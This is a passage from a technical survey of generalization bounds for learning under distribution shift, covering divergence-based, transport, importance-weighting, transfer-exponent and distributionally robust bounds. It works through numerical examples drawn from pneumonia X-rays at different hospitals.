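Part of that gap is unavoidable. Suppose the learner knows the source labels, both rows of shares, and that λ is at most 0.35. It cannot rule out a target hospital where every image with a score of 2 or more shows pneumonia. There, a cut-off of 3 has a target risk of 0.10 and a source risk of 0.25, which sum to 0.35 and so satisfy the limit on λ. The learner's cut-off of 5 has a target risk of 0.45 there, and no other target consistent with what the learner knows would make that risk higher. The unavoidable part of the gap is therefore 0.25, and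 the other 0.25 comes from looseness in the proof.

The bound is loose partly because the supremum is taken over all pairs of predictors, although the proof needs only the pair h and h*. The cut-offs 4 and 6 that set the divergence each have a source risk of 0.40. Neither can be h*, because the source risk of h* is at most λ, which is below 0.40. The bound also counts the source risk twice when the learner's predictor is h*, as it is here. It then equals R_T(h) + 2R_S(h) plus half the divergence, so it exceeds the target risk by at least 2R_S(h) even if the two input distributions are identical.

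### Rich classes and unobservable terms

The divergence depends on how rich the class is. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) notes that the H-divergence between any two distributions is zero if the class contains only the predictors "always 0" and "always 1", and is the total variation distance if the class contains every possible predictor.

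A richer class also tends to have a smaller λ, so enriching the class can improve the bound. If H contained all 64 ways of labelling the six scores, λ would be 0 and half the divergence would be 0.25, so the bound for the same cut-off would fall from 0.70 to 0.40. This improvement depends on there being only six possible inputs. For images, the divergence quickly nears its maximum as the class grows. Zech and colleagues trained a network that identified the hospital an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. If it erred equally often on images from each hospital, half the H-divergence for a class containing it is at least 0.998. The HΔH-divergence is at least as large if the class contains "always 0", because a predictor disagrees with "always 0" exactly where it predicts 1. The bound is then vacuous for almost any source risk, even if λ is zero.

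The supremum is also hard to compute. Ben-David and colleagues note that finding the best domain classifier exactly is intractable for most reasonable classes, and they approximate it by minimising a convex substitute for the error. Any worse domain classifier finds less than the largest difference, so it underestimates the divergence and the resulting "bound" may be false. The problem is worse when the divergence is part of a training objective and the search for the worst predictor gets little computing time. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) describes a training method that takes a single gradient step towards the supremum before each update of the model, and states that the remaining distance to the supremum may be large.

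The joint error λ includes a target risk, so estimating it requires target labels, which could be used to bound the learner's own target risk directly. The theorem was designed for settings without target labels, so λ has to be assumed. Zhao stresses that no alignment of the inputs can make the target error small if the best shared classifier is bad.

The theorem can still be useful in practice when a few target labels are combined with plentiful source labels. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that minimises α times the target error plus (1 − α) times the source error. For any predictor, this weighted risk differs from the target risk by at most (1 − α)(½d_{HΔH} + λ). In the example with scores, equal weights give a difference of at most 0.275. A higher α reduces this figure but puts more weight on the small target sample, whose average is noisier. The best α depends on the divergence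 and the two sample sizes, and its bound is never worse than the one from target data alone.

### Attempts to tighten the bound

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the divergence from right-or-wrong errors to other losses, such as the squared error in regression. The average loss of one predictor, measured against another's outputs, can differ between the source and the target. Their discrepancy distance is the largest such difference over all pairs of predictors. For the 0–1 loss, it is half the HΔH-divergence.

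With squared loss and linear predictors, the supremum is easy to compute. If every weight vector has length at most Λ, the difference between two predictors is a linear function with a weight vector of length at most 2Λ. The discrepancy is then 4Λ² times the largest absolute eigenvalue of M_S − M_T, where M_S and M_T are the matrices of average products of features. But linear predictors are a restrictive class. Two input distributions with the same matrix have a discrepancy of zero even if they do not overlap, and any difference in labelling that linear predictors cannot fit appears in the terms of the bound that the learner does not observe.

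Mansour and colleagues also replace λ. Let h_S be the best predictor on the source and h_T the best on the target. Their bound is

$$R_T(h) \le R_T(h_T) + R_S(h, h_S) + R_S(h_S, h_T) + \mathrm{disc}(S,T)$$

If h_S and h_T are the same predictor and the learner finds it, the bound is its target risk plus the discrepancy, without the double counting. If they differ, the bound can be worse than the original. In the example with scores, the best cut-off is 5 on the source and 3 on the target, and the two disagree on 40% of the source. The bound is 0.15 + 0 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.75. Computing two of the terms still requires target labels.

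The discrepancy also suggests an algorithm that reweights the source examples until the discrepancy is small. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, improved on this algorithm by not using a single fixed reweighting, and derived more favourable bounds. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that reweighting can increase λ without limit and without the learner noticing. In the earlier reweighting example, the source inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the target inputs between 0.9 and 1. If all target labels are 0, λ is 0.1 before reweighting. Moving all the source weight above 0.9 reduces the discrepancy from 0.9 to 0 but increases λ to 1, because the source and target now give opposite labels to the same inputs.

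Another approach reduces the number of pairs in the supremum. Zhang and colleagues (2019) fixed one member of the pair at the predictor that the learner actually uses. In the form that Stavropoulos gives, the shift term becomes

$$\mathrm{disc}_{h}(S,T) = \sup_{f \in H}\big[R_T(h,f) - R_S(h,f)\big]$$

This version also drops the absolute value, so a predictor f that disagrees with h less often in the target than in the source no longer increases the discrepancy. In the example with scores, no cut-off disagrees with 5 more often in the target than in the source, so the term is 0 and the bound falls to 0.50, which leaves only 0.05 of proof slack. However, the learner has to compute a new supremum for every predictor it considers, and Stavropoulos notes that estimating such discrepancies can be intractable even for simple classes. The bound also still includes λ, but he shows that a learner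 can avoid the source-risk term if it meets a criterion called shift multiaccuracy.

One can also restrict both members of the pair to predictors with low source risk. If λ is at most 0.35, then h* has a source risk of at most 0.35, and only the cut-offs 3 and 5 qualify. They disagree on 0.40 of the source and 0.35 of the target, so the shift term is 0.05 and the bound is 0.55. A set of predictors close to the best target predictor might be even smaller, but finding it would require target labels. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) raises a similar objection to local discrepancies, arguing that nobody can estimate them in standard domain adaptation, so the bounds are of no use to an algorithm.

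Neither restriction removes the main problem for neural networks. A class this rich may contain a predictor that agrees with h on every source input and disagrees with it on every target input, as x ⊕ y does in the red-pixel example. This predictor has the same source risk as h, so it stays in the restricted set and makes the shift term equal to 1.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) also removed λ. They treat the true labelling rule y* as another predictor and compare h with it directly. If the source and target share the same labelling rule, the target risk of h is exactly its source risk plus R_T(h, y*) − R_S(h, y*). The learner does not know y*, so it searches for a predictor f that maximizes R_T(h, f) − R_S(h, f), and the bound assumes that the difference for y* is no larger. According to *ODD* (2025), the reasoning behind this assumption is that nobody chose the true labels to make h fail. The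 paper also extends the bound to labelling rules that differ between source and target, but the bound then includes λ again.

The example with scores violates the assumption. The true difference is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, but the largest difference any cut-off achieves is 0, so the method would report 0.15 for a target risk of 0.20. If the search covered all 64 labellings, it would find a difference of 0.25 and report 0.40, which is a valid bound. The search therefore has to include a predictor whose difference is at least as large as the true one, without being so broad that it always finds a predictor that reverses h.

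| Bound in the example with scores | Value | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences between input distributions | 0.65 | Same labelling rule |
| HΔH-divergence | 0.70 | λ |
| Discrepancy distance | 0.75 | Risk of the best target predictor, and its disagreement with the best source predictor |
| Pairs with source risk at most 0.35 | 0.55 | λ |
| Discrepancy tied to h | 0.50 | λ |
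| Disagreement with true labels, searching cut-offs | 0.15 (false) | True labels no more harmful than the worst cut-off |

The true target risk is 0.20 in every row. The bound in the first row is lower than the bound in the second because it assumes more about the labels, not because it uses a better distance.

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, abandon the hypothesis class because distances based on VC dimension are loose for networks with very many parameters. They divide the space of examples into K cells and assume that the model's loss varies by at most ε within a cell. Shifts within a cell then add nothing to the distance, but the bound includes an extra 2ε to account for them. Large cells make ε large, while smaller cells raise the sampling penalty because more of them are needed. For a loss between 0 and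 1, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.35 with 1,000 cells and 1.12 with 10,000. Splitting the range of each of 100 measurements in two would create about 10³⁰ cells. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that ε is intractable without access to the target, and they replace it with a measure of how sharply the training loss curves around the trained parameters. They prove the link between ε and this measure for networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random. The cells contain labels as well as inputs, so counting the target examples in each cell requires target labels.

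### Features that look the same in both places

If the source and target inputs differ too much, a model can first turn them into features that differ less. The bound applies to features as well as to raw inputs, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues developed its first version with the choice of features in mind, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. Later researchers turned this idea into a training method with two competing networks. One network computes features from which a classifier predicts the labels, and the other predicts from the same features whether an input came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the features until the second network does no better than chance. This reduces the source risk and the divergence, but the third term, λ, also depends on the features, and nothing in the training controls it.

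Zhao and colleagues constructed an example where this fails completely. The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A predictor that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect on both, so λ is 0 for the class of intervals. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets of features uniform between 0 and 1, so the divergence is 0. But the label is now 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. At each feature value, any predictor that uses these features is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two risks add up to 1 and λ = 1.

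The bound for a predictor with no source errors is 1 both before and after this change. Before it, the divergence term is 1, because the inputs do not overlap, and λ is 0. Afterwards, the divergence term is 0 and λ is 1. Only the source risk and the divergence are observable to the learner, and both are now 0, so adaptation would appear to have succeeded. But the predictor's target risk is 1, although the original inputs allowed a risk of 0.

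A simpler argument shows that the problem is more general. If the features have the same distribution at Mount Sinai and the NIH, any classifier that uses them predicts pneumonia equally often at both. But pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images. A classifier that predicts pneumonia for a share q of images errs on at least |q − 0.342| of the Mount Sinai images and |q − 0.012| of the NIH images, so its two risks add up to at least 0.33. If it made no errors at Mount Sinai, it would err on at least 33% of the NIH images. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind, which also covers features whose distributions match only approximately. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) also notes that when label frequencies differ, a source-trained classifier may fail despite a low HΔH-divergence.

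*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) points out that features that align the wrong inputs make λ large for every class of classifiers, so a more powerful classifier on top of the features cannot make λ small. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a source input with label 0 and a target input with label 1 receive the same feature value, so no function of that value can label both correctly.

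### Optimal transport bounds

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules, measured on whichever input distribution makes it smaller. This makes the concept shift explicit. In their example, the average difference on the aligned features is 1, as it should be. On the original inputs, however, it has no definite value, because source and target do not overlap. It is 0.5 if we extend both "1 above −1/2" and the target rule to the whole line, but 0 if we extend both rules by the perfect interval.

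Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define concept shift by comparing labels at different inputs. They pair the inputs using optimal transport, which treats the source distribution as a pile of earth and finds the way of moving it into the shape of the target that minimises the total distance travelled. The result is a coupling γ, which pairs source inputs with target inputs. The entropic version adds to the distance β times a term that penalises couplings for departing from random pairing. The minimum of this total is the covariate shift. The concept shift is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs. Because each input in a pair occurs in its own distribution, the definition does not require the source and target to overlap.

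The bound follows from comparing the losses on each pair. Suppose the predictor's output changes by at most L_h times the distance between two inputs, and the loss changes by at most L′ times the change in output plus L times the change in label. The constants L_h, L′ and L are called Lipschitz constants. Averaging over the pairs gives

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + L_h L'\,(\text{covariate shift}) + L\,(\text{concept shift})$$

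This bound applies to regression and to noisy labels and involves neither a hypothesis class nor λ, but it requires a smooth predictor. A classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary has no finite L_h, so the bound applies to its continuous scores and not directly to its error rate. The constant is difficult to compute for large networks. Chen and Xia (2026) recommend measuring the shift in the learned features, where the rest of the model is often a simple linear layer.

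Zhao and colleagues' example, with its original inputs, shows why the entropy term matters. Every target input lies above every source input, so every coupling has the same average distance, 2. Labels always differ if x is paired with x + 2 and always agree if x is paired with 1 − x, so without the entropy term the concept shift could be 1 or 0. With any positive β, the unique optimal coupling pairs the inputs at random, which gives a concept shift of 0.5. The bound is still vacuous, however. With absolute loss, for which L and L′ are both 1, a constant prediction of 1/2 has a source risk of 0.5 and a bound of 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, and any predictor steep enough to do better on the source has a higher bound.

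Chen and Xia describe their bound as estimable, which is largely right for the covariate shift, since estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs. In high dimensions, however, the obvious estimate is much too large, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. The excess shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N examples and d dimensions, so with 20 features, halving it takes about a million times as much data. Chen and Xia therefore split each sample in two and use the distance between halves of the same sample to correct the estimate. The corrected estimate is more accurate, but it can fall below the true value, in which case the bound may not hold. Their convergence theorem for the corrected estimate also assumes β = 0, while their theorem for the concept shift requires β > 0, so no value of β satisfies both.

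The concept-shift estimate requires labelled samples from both the source and target distributions. It computes the coupling from the inputs and averages the distance between the labels of each pair. The 2025 paper concludes that the method enables "accurate pre-deployment error prediction", but this is possible only if someone has already labelled data from the deployment setting.

Noisy labels bias the estimate of concept shift upward. Suppose the source and target are identical and each label is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Two images that should have the same label then have different labels with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the estimate is about 0.18 even though there is no concept shift. Chen and Xia prove that this bias is never negative and give an upper bound on it in terms of the noise in the two sets of labels. The error bound therefore still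 holds, but it is looser.

The transport bound requires target labels, and counting the model's errors on those labels already bounds the target risk, so the bound adds little as a guarantee. It is more useful for diagnosis because, unlike an error count, it separates the inputs' contribution to the shift from the labels' contribution.

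## Bounds from overlap and density ratios

Most of the discrepancy bounds contain a term, such as λ, that a learner cannot compute without target labels. Under covariate shift and overlap, that term is unnecessary because the source distribution and the target's input distribution determine the target risk exactly. A learner can then estimate the target risk by giving more weight to source examples whose inputs are more common in the target than in the source.

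### Reweighting the source examples

The weight of an input is its density ratio, w(x) = T(x)/S(x), where T(x) and S(x) are the probabilities of x in the target and the source. Let ℓ_h(x) be the probability that h mislabels x, which is the same in both places under covariate shift. Then

$$R_T(h) = \sum_x T(x)\,\ell_h(x) = \sum_x S(x)\,w(x)\,\ell_h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\big[w(x)\,\ell_h(x)\big]$$

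The first equality requires covariate shift, and the second requires overlap because w(x) is undefined where S(x) is zero. The last expression is an average over the source, so the learner can estimate it from m source examples by adding up the weights of those that h gets wrong and dividing by m. This technique, called importance weighting, gives an unbiased estimate R̂_w(h), meaning that its expected value is the target risk.

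Suppose that the target hospital in the earlier example with ward and emergency patients treats no children. Ward images make up 90% of the source and 60% of the target, so their weight is 2/3. Emergency images make up 10% of the source and 40% of the target, so their weight is 4. With error rates of 2% on ward images and 20% on emergency images, the weighted average is 0.9 × 2/3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.20 = 0.092, which equals the target risk.

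In the original version of the example, 10% of the target images showed children and overlap failed. The weighted average is 0.09, but the target risk could be as high as 0.19. A learner that knows the weights can at least detect the omission, because the weights average 0.9 over the source instead of 1.

### The largest ratio and the second moment

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in a finite sample, because a few examples with large weights can dominate it. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derived bounds on this error for weights that the learner knows exactly. Their simplest bound uses the largest density ratio, M. The weighted loss on each example lies between 0 and M, so Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

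$$|R_T(h) - \hat R_w(h)| \;\le\; M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With M = 4, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.054, compared with 0.014 without shift. A maximum density ratio of 4 widens the margin as much as dividing the sample size by 16 would.

This is pessimistic if large weights are rare. A second bound therefore uses the second moment of the weights, d₂ = E_S[w(x)²], which limits the variance of the weighted loss:

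$$R_T(h) \;\le\; \hat R_w(h) + \frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3m} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

The largest ratio now appears in a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/m and soon becomes negligible. In the hospital example, d₂ is 0.9 × (2/3)² + 0.1 × 4² = 2, and the penalty is 0.035. Choosing the best of a million predictors adds ln(1,000,000) to ln(1/δ) and raises the penalty to 0.086.

Some of this comes from looseness in the proof, because a large weight only matters if the classifier errs on the point that carries it. The standard error of the weighted estimate in this example is just 0.006. Cortes and colleagues also give a version of the bound that accounts for the classifier's risk, and its penalty is about 0.015 at a risk of 0.092.

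The estimation error does depend on d₂, however. Suppose the class contains a predictor that is always wrong. Its target risk is 1, and its weighted error on the sample is the average of the sampled weights. The weights have variance d₂ − 1, so this average typically differs from 1 by about √((d₂ − 1)/m). Cortes and colleagues prove that for any class with such a predictor, the largest estimation error in the class is at least half this amount with a small, fixed probability. As a rule of thumb, m source examples carry about as much information as m/d₂ target examples.

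The density ratio has no upper bound for many pairs of distributions. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, calls the assumption of bounded weights "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". Its example is two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. They are nearly identical, but their density ratio grows without limit for inputs far from the mean. The ratio's second moment is only 1.0025, because inputs with huge weights hardly ever occur.

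For such cases, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that requires only that the weights have a finite second moment. Its penalty is proportional to √d₂ and shrinks roughly as m^(−3/8) rather than m^(−1/2), so halving it takes more than six times as much data instead of four. For a linear classifier on 100 measurements, with 100,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and d₂ = 2, the penalty is 0.57, compared with 0.187 for the ordinary bound without shift. PAC-Bayes bounds can use the same weights, and researchers have computed some of these bounds for image classifiers.

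### Small shifts in many features

The second moment of the density ratio multiplies across independent features, so small shifts in many features can make it large. Suppose that d features are independent and normal with variance 1, and that each has mean 0 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The density ratio is then exp(0.5 Σxⱼ − 0.125d), and its second moment under the source is exp(0.25d).

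| Features | Second moment of the weights | Target examples that 10,000 source examples are worth | Accuracy of the best classifier that tells source from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 7,788 | 60% |
| 20 | 148 | 67 | 87% |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | about 10⁻⁷ | 99.4% |

A shift of half a standard deviation is mild for a single feature, but the same shift in each of 20 features reduces the effective sample size by more than 99%. With 100 features, the bound is useless at any realistic sample size. Even a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in each of 2,000 features gives the density ratio a second moment of 148.

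With 100 features, a better proof would not help much because most of the gap is unavoidable. Half of the target inputs have features that sum to more than 50. In the source, this sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so it exceeds 50 with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. A sample of 10,000 source examples will almost certainly contain no such input. As with the unseen children, the classifier could be wrong on all of these inputs, so the worst target risk is at least 0.5.

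The hospitals in the pneumonia study were also far apart by this measure. Suppose the network that recognised the hospital system with more than 99.9% accuracy erred equally often on both. Then the images it assigns to one hospital have a probability of at least 0.999 at that hospital and at most 0.001 at the other. The density ratio averages at least 999 on those images, so d₂ is at least 0.001 × 999², or about 998. At best, 10,000 X-rays from one hospital carry as much information as about ten from the other. The same calculation gives a lower bound on d₂ from any classifier that separates source from target.

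Importance weighting can also fail with only two features, if the target is more spread out than the source. Cortes and colleagues simulated a task in which the source and target were each an even mixture of two normal distributions. One component had the same centre in both, while the other's centre lay in a different direction. The second moment of the weights is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. When the ratio was 0.75, the test error fell quickly as the sample grew, but when it was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples.

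Practitioners often cap the largest weights to stabilize the estimate, but this biases it. In the hospital example, a cap of 2 halves the weight of the emergency images. The expected estimate falls from 0.092 to 0.052, and 20% of the target no longer counts. A valid bound has to allow for errors on all of the missing 20%, so it is at least 0.252. In the simulation, capping the top 1% of weights made the classifier worse. Averaging the weights within groups of similar size, with the group size chosen by cross-validation, worked better than plain importance weighting.

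All of these bounds assume that the learner knows the weights. In practice, it has to estimate them from unlabelled inputs, for example by training a classifier to separate source from target and converting its probabilities into ratios. According to the blog post, estimating the weights is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is difficult in high dimensions. If the estimated weights are too low on inputs where the model being evaluated makes errors, the computed bound may be below the true risk.

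### The ε-weight ratio

The largest density ratio is infinite if even one target input in a million is missing from the source, although such an input can add almost nothing to the risk. The ε-weight ratio, which Aaronson and colleagues take from earlier work by Ben-David and others, ignores sets of inputs that are this rare in the target:

$$r(\varepsilon) = \inf_{E:\,P_T(E)\ge\varepsilon} \frac{P_S(E)}{P_T(E)}$$

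Here E is any set of inputs with a target probability of at least ε, and the infimum is the lowest ratio over all such sets. Suppose 1% of the target consists of inputs that never occur in the source, and the rest has the same mix as the source. In any set that makes up 5% of the target, inputs that occur in the source then account for at least 4% of the target, so the set's source probability is at least about 4%. The ratio r(0.05) is about 0.8, even though overlap fails.

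Aaronson and colleagues use this ratio to extend the classical theorem for a class of VC dimension V that contains the true labelling rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class that fits all the source examples has a target risk of at most ε, provided that the number of examples is at least

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{C\,V}{\varepsilon\, r(\varepsilon)}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon\, r(\varepsilon)}$$

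for some constant C. The proof is short. If a predictor errs on at least a share ε of the target, its errors have a source probability of at least ε·r(ε). The classical theorem says how many source examples it takes to expose every predictor with errors that frequent.

In the original hospital example, children make up 10% of the target and r(0.10) is 0, so no amount of source data can guarantee a target risk below 10%. At ε = 0.15, the worst set is all the children plus some emergency patients, and r(0.15) is 0.083, so a source risk below 1.25% guarantees a target risk below 15%.

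This measure allows small gaps in coverage, but it can still be very small when there are many features. In the Gaussian example, r(0.05) is about 0.001 with 20 features and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 100. The theorem also requires the class to contain the true rule.

### The transfer exponent

Density ratios and weight ratios count every set of inputs, including sets on which no predictor in the class would concentrate its errors. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, compare errors directly. The excess error of a predictor h, written E_S(h) on the source and E_T(h) on the target, is its risk minus the lowest risk in the class. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant C_ρ, every h in the class satisfies

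$$E_T(h)^{\rho} \;\le\; C_\rho\, E_S(h)$$

If the exponent ρ is 1, the target error is at most a constant times the source error. If ρ is 2 and the constant is 1, guaranteeing a target error of 1% requires a source error of 0.01%. A finite ρ implies that the best predictor on the source is among the best on the target, a condition Hanneke and Kpotufe treat as a relaxed form of covariate shift.

The transfer exponent can be small even when the source and target don't overlap. Suppose the class consists of linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and the target is the source with every input multiplied by 10. Each classifier gives x and 10x the same label, so its error rate is the same on the source and the target. The transfer exponent is therefore 1 with a constant of 1, even if the density ratio is infinite everywhere in the target.

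The exponent is larger when the source has few examples near the boundary between the labels. For example, suppose the classifiers are thresholds on a line and the true cut is at 0. Target inputs are spread evenly around 0, while the density of source inputs to the right of 0 is proportional to t, the distance from 0. A threshold placed at t has a target error proportional to t but a source error proportional to t², so ρ is 2. If the source and target are swapped, the exponent is 1. A symmetric distance such as the discrepancy has the same value in both directions.

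Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, with n_S labelled source examples and n_T labelled target examples, the best achievable excess error on the target is of the order of

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{V}{n_S}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_S)\rho}},\; \left(\frac{V}{n_T}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_T}}\right\}$$

where β_S and β_T describe the label noise, from 0 in the hardest case to 1 for labels without noise. One algorithm attains this rate up to logarithmic factors. For any learner, there is also a pair of distributions with exponent ρ on which it does no better than a constant times this rate, with a probability of at least about 2%. The rate is a minimum, so up to constants a learner loses nothing by ignoring the less informative sample, if it knows which one that is.

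If the noise is the same in the source and target, n_S source examples are worth about n_S^(1/ρ) target examples. For example, 10,000 source examples are worth about 100 target examples when ρ = 2. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) describes the exponent ρ as more optimistic than traditional discrepancies, since it can show that transfer is possible even when those discrepancies are large. Source data can be worth more than target data if they are less noisy or lie closer to the decision boundary.

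The algorithm does not need ρ as an input. It picks the predictor with the lowest source error among those whose error on the target sample is close to the lowest. However, its guarantee is a rate whose constants depend on ρ, C_ρ and the noise, which the learner does not observe. A hospital could use the theorem to see how quickly more source data would help, but not to find its current target risk.

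Hanneke and Kpotufe also describe a check that the learner can run with unlabelled target inputs. The check considers every predictor whose source error is nearly as low as the trained predictor's, and finds the largest share of target inputs on which any one of them disagrees with the trained predictor. If this share is small and the best source predictor is also best on the target, the source data are sufficient. A neural network would rarely pass this check, because its class can contain pairs of rules like x and x ⊕ y in the red-pixel example.

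### Rare tasks in in-context learning

Coverage of tasks can also matter, not only coverage of inputs. A model doing in-context learning infers a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, treat the training tasks as draws from a distribution π, and assume that a well-trained model makes the predictions given by Bayes' rule with π as the prior.

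The expected distance between the task that the model infers and the true task θ* has an upper bound that depends on π, a probability distribution over tasks. After n examples in the prompt, the main term that depends on π is proportional to ln(1/π(θ*))/n. This term grows only logarithmically as the true task becomes rarer under π, because each example in the prompt adds evidence about which task it is. If π gives no probability to the true task or any task near it, which corresponds to a failure of overlap, the error may not shrink to zero however long the prompt is.

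The size of ln(1/π) depends on the tails of π, meaning how quickly the probability falls for unusual tasks. Consider tasks described by one number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At 10 standard deviations, ln(1/π) is 51 for a normal distribution but only 9.7 for a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. At 1.5 standard deviations, it is lower for the normal distribution, at 2.0 compared with 2.8 for the t-distribution. Both distributions have the same total probability, so putting more on extreme tasks leaves less for moderately unusual ones.

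Azizian and Hasan tested this by training transformers on linear regression tasks drawn from t-distributions with the same variance but different tails, and shifting the test tasks away from the training mean. With unlimited training tasks, lighter-tailed distributions gave lower errors for small shifts and heavier-tailed ones gave lower errors for large shifts. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared. A second theorem accounts for this, because its bound on the difference between training error and error on new tasks is weaker when tails are heavier. Similar experiments on random processes also favoured heavy tails for large shifts. These were all small numerical tasks, so the size of the trade-off in language models is uncertain.

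### Covariate shift and overlap in real data

Everything from importance weighting to the ε-weight ratio assumes covariate shift, which nobody can verify without target labels. If the labelling rule changes, the reweighted estimate can be wrong by up to the average change in the rule over the target inputs, no matter how much source data the learner has.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much such changes matter in tabular data. They compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations on five datasets, three from the US census and two on taxi trips and traffic accidents. Most of the shifts were between places, such as from one US state to another. To separate the causes of a drop in accuracy, they compared source and target on a shared distribution of inputs that are common in both. A drop on these inputs must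 come from a change in the labelling rule, and they attributed the rest to the change in inputs.

In 169 pairs of source and target, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Changes in the labelling rule accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of these pairs, although the paper's introduction puts the share at 80%. This figure covers only pairs with large drops, so it does not describe shifts in general. For a shift from 2010 to 2017 in public health insurance data, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and changes in the labelling rule accounted for only 13% of that drop. To obtain a large drop caused mainly by changes in the inputs, Liu and colleagues had to construct one by changing the mix of younger and older people within California.

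In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a model trained in California predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. It was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico, and a change in the labelling rule accounted for 89% of the drop. Perfect density ratios would therefore have left about nine of the ten points unexplained. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause most such changes, since people with the same recorded features may face different local economies. They expect the problem to be smaller for images and text, which people usually label by looking at the input itself. But the rule can change there too, as it may have between the hospitals in the pneumonia study.

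Adding a feature can restore covariate shift. When Liu and colleagues added a variable for English proficiency to the income model, its accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7% and the accuracy drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Part of the apparent difference in the labelling rule was a difference in inputs that the data had not recorded.

But more features make overlap harder to satisfy. Suppose a hospital records 100 independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" for half of its patients, and the share of "yes" answers at a second hospital is higher by the same amount for every feature. The largest density ratio stays below 4 only if that share is at most 50.7%. At 60%, the largest ratio would be about 83 million and the second moment 51. Real features are often correlated, which can make these numbers less extreme, but adding a feature never reduces the largest ratio or the second moment.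 Recording more about each patient to make covariate shift believable can therefore loosen the bound.

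## Worst-case bounds over distributions near the source

Importance weighting requires an unchanged labelling rule and enough target inputs to estimate the weights. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) requires neither. Its user chooses a distance D between distributions and a radius ρ, and the uncertainty set is the ball of all distributions within ρ of the source. The learner computes a predictor's worst risk in this ball, or looks for the predictor whose worst risk is lowest:

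$$\min_{h}\;\sup_{T:\,D(T,S)\le\rho} R_T(h)$$

The radius sets how broad the assumption is. Enlarging the ball cannot lower a given predictor's worst risk, because the larger ball still contains every distribution in the smaller one. If the target lies inside the ball, the worst risk is a valid bound on the target risk, apart from sampling error, but source data alone cannot show whether the target is inside.

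### Balls of reweighted distributions

For classifiers, the most common balls use an f-divergence. Let w be the density ratio between target and source, taken here over pairs (x, y) instead of inputs alone, and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is

$$D_f(T\,\|\,S) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[f(w)\big]$$

Setting f(w) = w ln w gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence, which equals the second moment of the weights minus 1.

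These balls contain only reweighted versions of the source. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, exclude every target that gives probability to a pair the source never produces. The two divergences above exclude such targets automatically, because w would be infinite. A ball around a hospital that never X-rays children therefore cannot contain a hospital that does, whatever its radius.

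The restriction also applies to labels. If each X-ray in the source always has the same label, no target in the ball contains that X-ray with the opposite label, so the ball covers only covariate shift. If the labels are noisy, a target can make an input's rarer label more common, so the ball also includes some concept shift.

The supremum over a KL ball looks hard to compute, but it has a dual form that requires a search over only one number, γ:

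$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(T\|S)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_T[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \gamma\ln \mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{\ell/\gamma}\big]\Big\}$$

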